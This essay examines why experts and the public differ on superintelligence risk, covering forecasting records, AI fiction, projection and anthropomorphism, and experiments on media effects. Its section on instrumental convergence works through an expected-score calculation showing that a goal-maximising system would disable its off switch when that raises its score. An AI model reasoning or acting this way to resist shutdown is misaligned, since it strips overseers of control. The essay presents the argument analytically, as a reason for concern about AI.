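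Self-selection is harder to dismiss. People who think AI will transform the world for the better have a good reason to go into AI research, and people who fear it may go into AI safety. Experts could therefore be optimistic on average and deeply divided even if their training changed nobody's mind. Choosing to attend a single event can be associated with a larger difference in views than years of training. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median probability of around 50% in answer to a similar question about extinction and disempowerment, ten times the researchers' 5%. None of the surveys above followed people as they became experts, so they cannot separate the effect of learning about AI from people's reasons for learning about it.

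Values probably matter as well. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, which found that knowledge alone didn't explain why the two groups saw its risks differently. The larger weight that AI experts gave to benefits fits this finding.

Financial interest could make industry researchers play down the dangers, and in Field's survey they were the group most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But academics gave similar answers, and safety researchers are also paid to work on a problem they call serious. Some people in the industry also warn of the danger themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support tools for controlling its pace. It's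 hard to explain the statement as salesmanship, although the signatories were not quite sacrificing their own interests. They asked only for the option of a slowdown, and a slowdown that applied to every company would not put their own employer at a disadvantage.

Self-selection and values can explain why experts disagree with one another, which knowledge alone can't. How much each contributes to the difference between expert and public attitudes is unknown.

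### Whose forecasts came true?

Experts could still deserve more trust if their predictions were better. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

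Some of the errors were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September.

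Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI improving itself to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. According to Todd, most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Eighteen months is also a short period for judging forecasters, because anyone who always expects rapid progress will look wise when progress happens to be rapid.

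Todd's comparison is good evidence that people close to the technology predict its abilities better than others do. Someone who dismissed superintelligence because AI companies always exaggerate should take it seriously. But predicting that a machine will be able to do something is different from predicting what will happen once it can:

chance of catastrophe = chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance of catastrophe if they do.

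The forecasts that Todd scored bear almost entirely on the first factor. Two researchers could both think there is a 90% chance of superintelligence, but one might put the chance that it would lead to catastrophe at 1% and the other at 50%. Their overall estimates would then be 0.9% and 45%, and a perfect record of forecasting results on mathematics tests would not show which of them is right. Nobody has a record on the second factor because no one has built a superintelligence, and if the pessimists are right, people may not survive to score the forecasts.

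Faster progress weakens one argument for being relaxed. In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and those who meant that it was many decades away now have less reason to think so. Faster progress affects the researchers' 5% median less, because the question didn't set a deadline, so slow progress alone would not have lowered the answer.

Expecting rapid progress doesn't explain the public's worry either. The public underestimated AI more than experts did, yet in the German study the public worried more about losing control of it.

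## What stories do people tell about superintelligent machines, and what do they project onto them?

Most stories about intelligent machines start with something people want, such as a tireless servant or a longer life, and many end with the machine becoming a danger. Many people may well have picked up their fear of superintelligence from these stories, but that wouldn't make the fear mistaken. Some critics conclude that it is mistaken, because they think people are projecting human fears onto a machine.

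### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for their 2019 paper *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The table adds a story to illustrate each pair.

| Hope | Matching fear | A story that contains both |
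|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | "Be Right Back" (2013), an episode of *Black Mirror*: a grieving woman buys an artificial copy of her dead partner and finds that it isn't really him |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947): robots do all the work and stop people from doing anything risky |
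| Gratification: having one's desires fulfilled | Alienation: people no longer needing each other | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with an AI, which outgrows him and leaves |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us | *The Terminator* (1984): a military defence network tries to exterminate humanity |

The technology that fulfils each of these hopes also makes the matching fear possible. Someone who replaces her failing body with machinery may live for centuries but lose much of what made her who she was. If machines do all the work, nobody needs to hire people. A machine companion that never gets tired or disagrees is easier company than a person, so people may stop making the effort with each other. A weapon that can outthink the enemy's generals can probably outthink its owner's too.

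Dihal argues in a lecture that machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that these qualities would also give them the autonomy to refuse. Cave and Dihal write in *The automaton chronicles* (2018) that people want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Dihal's argument explains the fear of uprising well, but the other three fears don't require a machine that disobeys. The robots in "With Folded Hands", for example, have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, and follow these orders so strictly that people have nothing left to do.

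Cave and Dihal drew their scheme from English-language Western stories, and it has no separate category for people who use AI to harm other people. A dictator with an army of intelligent weapons would fulfill his hope of dominance, but his victims could fear him without fearing an uprising by the machines. The gap is significant because more Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so on their own.

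### What British people made of the eight stories

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* (2019) reports a survey of 1,078 members of an online panel, weighted to represent the UK population. It came out more than three years before ChatGPT, so its figures don't show what British people think now.

In the survey, 85% of respondents had heard of AI. Of the 622 who described it in their own words, 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, but respondents weren't asked where their ideas came from, so we can't tell how many got them from fiction.

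Participants then read one sentence about each hope and fear. The sentence about uprising, that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", comes closest to describing superintelligence. Participants rated each sentence from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. They measured likelihood in the same way.

| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
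|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only the stories about ease and immortality excited more people than they concerned. The sentence for gratification described AI as a "perfect friend" who is always there to listen, but it concerned nearly three times as many people as it excited. Cave and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed the fear hidden in the hope. It might also mean that some people disliked the idea of AI and would have been wary of anything it offered.

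The better known a story in the table was, the more people thought it would come true, with a correlation of 0.82 across the eight stories. How well known a story was had almost no correlation with how many people it concerned (0.03). Hearing a story often may make it seem more likely without making it more frightening. But people may also have heard most about things that were already happening, such as computers taking over tasks. Eight averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the correlation among individuals is probably much weaker.

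### Rebellion and the end of the world

Stories about artificial servants are much older than computers, but in the earliest ones the servants don't rebel. In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, the god Hephaestus makes golden maidens to help him in his forge. Another Greek epic features Talos, a bronze giant who throws boulders at anyone invading Crete. Cave and Dihal think these machines mostly represented simple hopes for an obedient servant and a tireless soldier. The World Economic Forum's *This is what the ancient Greeks had to say about robotics and AI* (2019), an article on the classicist Adrienne Mayor's research, takes the darker view that none of these myths ends well once the artificial beings reach Earth. The two views are compatible, since Hephaestus's maidens stay with him and aren't sent to Earth.

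In medieval legends, scholars such as Roger Bacon build a bronze head that can answer any question. Frightened people sometimes destroy the head, though it has done nothing wrong. The moral is that its maker claimed a power that belonged to God. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) the creature turns on its maker, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) a whole class of artificial workers destroys its masters. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour.

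Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, links these rebellions to conflicts of their time, *R.U.R.* to the oppression of industrial workers and *The Terminator* to the late Cold War. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) suggests that the fear of domination by AI might reflect a history in which some groups justified ruling others by claiming to be more intelligent. On this view, writers project their society's motives onto machines, giving them the grievances of workers or the ambitions of colonial rulers. This interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't show why audiences find the stories frightening, since someone can be scared by *The Terminator* without thinking about the Cold War.

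Talk about superintelligence also resembles religious prophecies about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson describe how the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others borrowed the structure of Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. Believers in what scholars call "Apocalyptic AI" see the mind as separate from the body, much like software from hardware. They feel trapped by brains that learn slowly and bodies that die, and expect to escape by uploading their minds into a glorious new world of computation. Kurzweil predicts that the "singularity" will come by 2045. At that point, AI would rapidly outstrip human intelligence and change the world beyond recognition. Goode considers this as much prophecy as prediction, and notes that critics have mocked it as a "rapture of the nerds".

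The religious pattern fits hopes for superintelligence better than fears of it. In Revelation, God judges the wicked and the faithful live on in a perfect world. If an indifferent machine caused human extinction, nobody would be judged, saved or resurrected. The resemblance to religion is therefore a better argument against the hopes than against the fears. It is still a weak argument, because whether people can upload their minds depends on brains and computers, not on how much the idea resembles heaven.

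### The computer as an inkblot

Projection means attributing one's own or one's society's motives, hopes and fears to a machine. In *Computer as Rorschach*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle (1980) compared computers to the inkblots of the Rorschach test. The blots don't represent anything in particular, so what someone sees in them may reveal her own concerns. Computers are similarly hard to describe. Everyone can agree that a knife is sharp and that a plane flies, but saying that a computer "executes programs" explains very little, so people compare it to something more familiar, often a person.

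Turkle interviewed people who worked with computers or had them at home. One engineer felt like a cog at work and spent much of his free time programming a home computer, which he could control completely. A former hacker preferred large programs that were almost out of control. Both were experts, but they disagreed about what made a program good. Turkle argues that people often turn such personal preferences into general beliefs about what computers are and what they will do to society.

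Turkle also followed 25 college students through their first programming course. At first, many saw the computer as complex and powerful, but by the end about half saw it as something like a giant calculator. Several dismissed the idea that a large program could become too complicated for anyone to understand. They had learned real facts about computers, but from small programs they could easily control. This is a problem for the knowledge deficit model, because a lesson can make people less worried by giving them a misleading picture. Turkle's remedy was still better teaching, and she suggested that beginners might start by modifying a large existing program.

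Turkle also thought that complaints about computers could hide complaints about people. An airline clerk who tells angry customers that "our computer fouled up" doesn't have to discuss her employer's booking policy. Fear of superintelligence might work the same way. In the UK survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some said that companies and politicians never listen. When people like them say that machines will take control, they may partly mean that they already have little control themselves.

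This is a reasonable interpretation, but interviews can't show how common such projection is. Turkle also acknowledges that the comparison with inkblots is limited, because a computer, unlike an inkblot, affects the world whatever people see in it. A person who feels powerless at work could be projecting that feeling onto AI and still be right that AI will leave her with less power.

### Does a machine need human motives to seek power?

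Anthropomorphism means describing or treating a non-human thing as if it had human traits. It is broader than projection, which means attributing one's own traits or desires to something else. A driver who says her car "wants" to veer left is anthropomorphising it without necessarily projecting a desire of her own.

According to the Royal Society, storytellers make intelligent machines look and behave like people because humans are the most intelligent beings they know, the machines in their stories often do human jobs, and films need actors. People may think about real AI in a similar way. Humans compete for status and territory, and they know what it is like to live under a tyrant, so they may assume that anything very intelligent will want to rule. One objection is that people who fear a power-seeking machine are reading a human motive into it, since a machine has no ancestors who survived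 by winning fights. In *Living machines in our cultural imagination*, Szollosy traces the demonisation of robots to 200-year-old fears about the Enlightenment and industrialisation, but warns against dismissing these fears as mere inaccuracies.

People who take the danger seriously accept part of the objection. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, rejects the idea that AIs will take revenge on people for making them work without pay. A machine can be highly intelligent without being able to feel resentment. But it can also pursue a goal without emotions. The chess computer Deep Blue had no desire to win, yet it kept finding winning moves and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

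Instrumental convergence applies the same reasoning to power, and a simple calculation shows when it holds. Suppose a system gets a score of G for finishing a task and nothing if it fails. There is a probability s that someone will switch it off before it finishes, and it can prevent this by disabling the switch, at a cost of c. Then:

expected score if it leaves the switch alone = (1 − s) × G

expected score if it disables the switch = G − c

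Disabling the switch gives the higher expected score whenever s × G exceeds c. If G is 100, s is 0.1 and c is 2, the system's expected score is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 98 if it disables it. The calculation includes no term for fear of death or love of power.

The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead, understands what the switch does and chooses whatever gives the highest expected score. Its designers could also change the scoring. If leaving the switch alone earned the system an extra 10 points, its expected score for doing so would rise to 100, and it would no longer have a reason to disable the switch. But designers may not be able to reliably build such a preference into a system much more intelligent than they are, and whether they can is an engineering question that studying human psychology won't answer.

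Anthropomorphism may also be less of a mistake for some systems than for others. Language models learn from text full of human ambition, jealousy and revenge, so they might reproduce some of the behaviour that goes with these motives without feeling anything. Deep Blue didn't learn from such text, so it is an imperfect guide to how later systems will behave.

The opposite error is to assume that a machine must be cold, rigid and logical, which *If Anyone Builds It* calls mechanomorphism. In 1989, Kasparov called the idea of a computer becoming world champion "ridiculous", partly because he thought machines lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996, Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". The computer had found the move by searching through possible positions, without anything like human intuition. Turkle's students made a similar mistake when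 they assumed a giant calculator couldn't surprise them.

People can make both errors at once. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines are supposed to be coldly rational, yet they feel disgust at human emotions. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a superintelligence would know what people wanted but might not care, rather than hating them or being too stupid to understand its instructions. Bostrom holds a similar view, which a journalist summarized by comparing AI to a hurricane, "something strong, but indifferent" (quoted in *The Kingdom of Machines*, a blog post on the history of these fears).

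This reply defends an argument that many people who fear superintelligence may never have heard. Someone's worry about superintelligence could be justified even if it rests on a mistaken expectation of resentful robots.

### Do the stories distract people or help them think?

In a report based on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society warns that stories about humanoid robots can draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. It says frightening stories are common because a film about a perfect world, where nothing goes wrong, would be dull, and because studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. The number of films about murderous machines is therefore a poor guide to how likely such machines are.

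Other critics reject the danger itself. *Should we be afraid of AI?* compares people who worry about ultra-intelligent machines to someone who enters a dark room and panics about monsters instead of turning on the light. It calls true AI "utterly implausible", which now seems overconfident because AI has since progressed much faster than most forecasters expected. The Royal Society's 2018 report also described much of the technology in stories as decades or even centuries away, an estimate that now looks far too cautious.

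The concern about distraction doesn't depend on those timescales, but it does depend on the assumption that worrying about distant dangers reduces people's concern about present ones. There is some evidence against this. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one problem with AI tended to worry about the others too. Stories could still distract a parliamentary committee with time for only one inquiry, or a newspaper that illustrates every article about AI with the Terminator.

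Goode accepts that much popular coverage of AI is sensational and misleading, but argues that people need "evocative stories" as well as knowledge. Superintelligence is abstract because it involves difficult technology and lies in the future. A story gives people something to picture and a reason to care. Frightening stories can also be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fears about nuclear power had helped make engineers more careful about safety.

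A story can get people interested in a danger while giving them the wrong idea of it. A viewer who pictures robot soldiers may expect a war that humans could win, and may feel reassured that her own computer has no body. Goode doesn't measure whether films lead people into serious discussion, and the Royal Society's workshops didn't measure whether films distract them. We would need experiments on how stories affect audiences to decide between the two views.

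### Does a fear's origin in fiction discredit it?

After a group of prominent scientists and executives called for safeguards on AI, a commentator for New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) replied that "the singularity is science fiction" and that nobody had yet made a system that was even slightly intelligent. Calling the singularity science fiction only describes where people had come across the idea, whereas his claim about existing systems was an argument about technology that later progress could prove wrong.

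Sounding like science fiction isn't enough reason to dismiss an idea. H. G. Wells described an invasion from Mars in *The War of the Worlds* (1898) and atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), three decades before anyone built one. Someone who dismissed both as science fiction would have been right about the Martians but wrong about the bombs. To tell the difference, she would have needed to know something about Mars and atoms.

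The origin of a fear does affect whether the fear counts as evidence. Suppose someone takes widespread fear of superintelligence as a sign that it is dangerous. In Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence is:

chance that people would fear it if it were dangerous ÷ chance that people would fear it if it were safe.

If films would have frightened people whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, the fear is equally likely in both cases. Its strength as evidence is then 1, so the odds of danger stay the same. The popularity of a fear that comes entirely from films is therefore not evidence for or against the danger. To conclude that the fear is mistaken, a critic would have to show that people are more likely to fear superintelligence if it is safe, or find evidence about the machines themselves.

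The same rule applies to optimism. If someone trusts AI because she grew up with C-3PO, the helpful robot in *Star Wars*, that doesn't make AI dangerous. The origin of a fear also has no bearing on the separate arguments for it. Whether the calculation about the off switch is sound doesn't depend on whether the person making it has seen *The Terminator*.

Fiction is a better reason to doubt the details of a fear. Storytellers choose details to make a plot exciting, and each extra detail can only make a prediction less likely:

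chance of losing control to robot soldiers = chance of losing control × chance that robot soldiers are involved if we do.

If the chance of losing control were 10%, and one in 20 such cases involved robot soldiers, the chance of the film's version would be only 0.5%. A critic who showed that the robot soldiers are absurd would therefore barely reduce the estimate of the overall danger.

### How to test for projection

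Projection is difficult to test. Turkle describes people who insisted that intelligent computers could exist only in science fiction, then added that nobody should allow them. She saw this as a sign of strong feelings about the line between people and machines. But if worry counts as expressed fear and calm as suppressed fear, no answer could count against the theory.

A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring people's own motives separately from their beliefs about machines. One version of the theory predicts that people who want power over others are more likely to expect a superintelligence to seek power. Participants could first answer questions about their own ambitions. A few weeks later, the researcher could randomly assign them to read either a vague description of a superintelligence or a precise one that explains its goals and how it makes decisions. Everyone would then rate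 how likely the machine is to seek power:

expected power-seeking = b₀ + b₁D + b₂A + b₃(D × A).

D is the person's own desire for power, and A is 1 for the vague description and 0 for the precise one. The link between wanting power and expecting the machine to seek it is b₁ after the precise description and b₁ + b₃ after the vague one. If people project their own desires onto a vaguely described superintelligence, the link should be positive after the vague description and weaker after the precise one, so b₃ should be above zero. The researcher should also ask participants how much they think other people want power, because someone who has spent years among ruthless colleagues may have become ambitious and also learned to expect ambition everywhere, without projecting her own.

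If a large study found no link after the vague description, that would be good evidence against this version of the theory. Turkle's airline clerk suggests another version, in which people who feel powerless expect machines to take control. The researcher would have to choose between these predictions before seeing the data, because otherwise she could use the theory to explain fear among either the powerful or the powerless.

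## Do films, fiction and wording change what people think?

People who watch a lot of science fiction tend to be slightly more favourable to new technology. This doesn't show that the films changed their views, because people who already like technology are more likely to watch them. Experiments can separate the two explanations, but those described below are short and mostly small, and none showed people a film about superintelligence and then measured how worried they were.

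### How a story could change an attitude

Cultivation theory, which grew out of research on television violence in the 1970s, holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Someone who watches murder mysteries every night, for example, may overestimate how common murder is. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres. A person who has seen dozens of films about rebellious machines might come to expect machines to rebel, even though no single film convinced her. If so, her attitude should depend on how much she has watched over many years.

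Narrative transportation means becoming absorbed in a story. An absorbed viewer is less likely to argue with what she sees, and caring about a character may make an unlikely event feel plausible. A single film could therefore change attitudes, but only among viewers who become absorbed in it.

A story might also supply an example that is easy to recall. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that people tend to form opinions from whatever comes to mind most easily, and that they recall an idea more easily if they have met it often or recently. Someone can pick up such an example without seeing the film it comes from. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that "every article that came out about our work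 had a Terminator in it".

*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes research by Rapp and colleagues which found that people use information from stories to answer questions about the real world. They did so less often when the story had a fantastic setting than when it had an ordinary one. Science fiction may therefore influence people less than realistic drama.

### What science fiction viewers think

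For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 US residents in spring 2020, using quotas for age, education and gender. They had first run focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios realistic. That person expected a system that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product, which is quite unlike the plot of *Terminator 2*.

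In the survey, respondents who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe AI could take over the world. Their beliefs were more closely related to whether they thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically. The table shows percentages and R² values calculated from the published counts.

| Belief | Portrayals are realistic | Portrayals are unrealistic | R² |
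|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 0.3% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 1.7% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 1.6% |
| Could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 6.6% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 4.1% |

Nader and colleagues report that the difference in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.005), but their counts don't support this. If there were no link, chance would produce a gap this large about 19% of the time.

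The last row shows that people who found the film portrayals realistic were more optimistic about AI, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear AI because they believe what they see in films. They may have been thinking of helpful robots, which respondents associated with AI more often than they did killer robots. But the comparisons don't control for other factors. Younger people, men and people with more education were more optimistic about AI, and if they also found films more realistic, that could account for some of the link.

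In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 US adults in February 2024 about two technologies that don't exist yet, mind uploading and terraforming (making another planet habitable). They controlled for many more variables: age, gender, race, education, income, religion, political ideology and overall viewing of films and television.

The table shows their main results, converted into standardised effects. The figures in brackets are upper limits on the extra variance explained. The figures for science fiction include any indirect link through absorption in the stories.

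| Attitude | Watching science fiction | Following science and technology news |
|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading | 0.23 (5%) | 0.26 (7%) |
| Support for terraforming | 0.13 (2%) | 0.27 (7%) |
| Belief that mind uploading is likely | No clear link | 0.26 (7%) |
| Belief that terraforming is likely | 0.09 (1%) | 0.26 (7%) |

Frequent viewers were more favourable to mind uploading, even though *Black Mirror* has told several frightening stories about it. If such stories simply frightened people, frequent viewers should have been less favourable. However, someone could support mind uploading and still dread superintelligence.

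Brewer and Cuddy also found that people who felt more immersed in science fiction were more supportive of terraforming and more likely to expect both technologies. This fits narrative transportation, but the immersion measure is a poor test of it because respondents who seldom watched science fiction automatically scored zero. The score therefore partly reflects how much people watched.

### Why the correlations mislead

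Interest in technology can produce a link between watching science fiction and supporting new technology even if the films have no effect. With everything measured in standard deviations:

correlation between viewing and support = effect of viewing + (correlation between interest and viewing × effect of interest).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that interest has a correlation of 0.5 with viewing and an effect of 0.5 on support. If the films have no effect, the correlation between viewing and support is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about the size of the link with support for mind uploading. If the films reduce support, with an effect of −0.15, the correlation is still positive, at −0.15 + 0.25 = 0.10. A survey could therefore find science fiction fans to be enthusiastic about technology even though the films had made them less so.

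Brewer and Cuddy partly dealt with this problem by controlling for how closely people followed science and technology news, which usually reflects interest in the subject. But someone can love gadgets and never read the news, so interest probably still has some influence on the results.

*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* shows the same problem more clearly. It describes a preliminary study at a London cinema event where visitors could interact with a robot that mimicked their faces. People who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots, but the audience probably included few people who dislike both robots and films about them.

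One improvement is to survey the same people twice and see whose attitudes change. Brewer and colleagues did this with a nationally representative panel of Americans in 2020. People who followed technology news became more supportive of AI over time. The link between science fiction viewing and attitude change depended on people's other habits, such as how much they followed technology news or talked about technology. This design controls for some of the lasting differences between science fiction fans and other people, but fans might still respond differently to events between the two surveys.

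### Vivid bad futures and vague good ones

Films could affect what people can imagine without changing what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) tested this idea in *Envisioning AI futures* by interviewing 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, and half in 2024–25. None of the students studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

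The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student really expected. Many described the bad future easily by borrowing from films, with humans fighting robots or living under a machine dictatorship. One said, "Like the Matrix!" Descriptions of the good future were usually shorter and vaguer. Students hoped for better health care or robots that would wash the dishes, and much of what they described was close to the present. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of detailed stories about good futures.

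Most of the students thought that science fiction exaggerated real problems, and they tended to place its worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. Only two considered it highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

Fifty of the 60 nevertheless mentioned science fiction without being prompted, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it. This fits the idea that people use whatever example comes to mind first, and it suggests that the number of films someone has seen may be a poor measure of their exposure to the plots.

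The interviews are good evidence of how these students talked, but weaker evidence that films caused the gap. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment on any subject. To test whether films are the cause, a researcher could give half the participants a detailed story about a good future with AI and see whether they then described one of their own more fully than the other half did. Asking about a technology with fewer famous disaster films would also help.

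The sample was small and included only young, educated people in one city. The students in the second group relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience of AI, as one would expect after ChatGPT's release. But the two groups contained different people, so some of the change may reflect who took part. The interviews didn't measure how worried participants were.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. For example, someone who sees *The Terminator* as exaggerated may think the same of a warning about losing control of AI. If this is common, films may sometimes make people take superintelligence less seriously.

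*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, describes Jenny Kitzinger's argument that scientists use science fiction as an alibi: if they can attribute public fear of a technology to Hollywood, they don't have to discuss whether the fear is reasonable. Pintér concludes that science fiction's influence on the public is complex and depends heavily on context.

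### Does it matter if writers describe AI as human?

Journalists often write that an AI "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics worry that this wording encourages people to project human qualities onto machines and so misjudge what the machines can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it changes people's views.

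The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and randomly assigned them to read one of five packets of articles. Two packets were about large language models (LLMs) and differed mainly in their wording. For example, people given one packet read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other packet referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Two more packets, about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, differed in the same way. The fifth packet, which they called Doomsday, contained warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

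Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. One statement about control was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to a common worry about superintelligence. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants.

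To isolate the effect of the wording, the researchers compared how much people's answers changed:

effect of wording = average change with human-like wording − average change with plain wording.

They then measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, the same ratio that Bayes' rule uses. A factor well above 1 favours an effect, one well below 1 favours no effect, and one near 1 is inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that a treatment made little difference.

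With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including views on loss of control. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. For LLMs alone, the result on loss of control was also inconclusive. This matters here because people are more likely to associate superintelligence with a chatbot than with a system that recommends films.

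The experiment could also have missed a small effect. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)².

About 360 people read each kind of wording, so the experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. For LLMs alone, with about 170 people per version, it could reliably detect effects of about 0.3 or more. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that smaller effects could still matter if people read such wording every day for years.

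The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet became less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). These Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, although the packet was about catastrophic risks.

The change in views about safety testing is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, in the same order for every participant. People may have been less confident partly because the second set was harder to answer optimistically. This doesn't undermine the comparison between wordings, since both groups answered the same two sets, but it does weaken the Doomsday result, which only compares people's answers before and after the reading. The result for the question about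 society is more convincing because that question was the same both times, though some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected.

The experiment therefore suggests that an article's content affects people more than whether it describes AI as human. It provides little evidence about fiction, because every packet contained only non-fiction, and none about how long the effects last, because participants gave their second set of answers in the same session.

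### What happens when people watch a film or see an image?

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with dementia who befriends his robot carer. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Both are science fiction set in the near future, but only the first is about a robot. Students answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5 immediately afterwards and again about two weeks later.

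| Difference between the robot film and the control film | Immediately | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How clear an idea viewers had of care robots | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Willingness to use a robot | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The first row shows a large effect, more than one standard deviation, that hardly faded in two weeks. Neither figure in the second row is statistically significant, and each has a margin of error of about half a point, so the film could have made people noticeably more willing to use a robot or slightly less willing.

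Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave viewers a clearer idea of care robots, those with a clearer idea felt that using one fitted their own principles better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one:

indirect effect = 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30.

Only the first of these numbers comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations among the students, and those who already liked robots might have been both more willing to use one and more attentive to what it could do. The evidence for the indirect effect is therefore weaker than the evidence for the effect on clarity.

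The two films absorbed their viewers equally, so absorption alone can't explain why one group had a clearer idea of robots. The result also comes from a single film with a friendly portrayal of robots. Appel and colleagues recognise that a film about a murderous robot might give viewers an equally clear idea of robots but make them less willing to own one.

People can become more comfortable with robots without considering them safer. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports an experiment in which videos changed whether people believed robots could have conscious minds. Those who came to believe it expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff, but they considered robots about as threatening to human safety and jobs as the other participants did. A film that makes viewers fond of a robot may do little to change how dangerous they think robots are.

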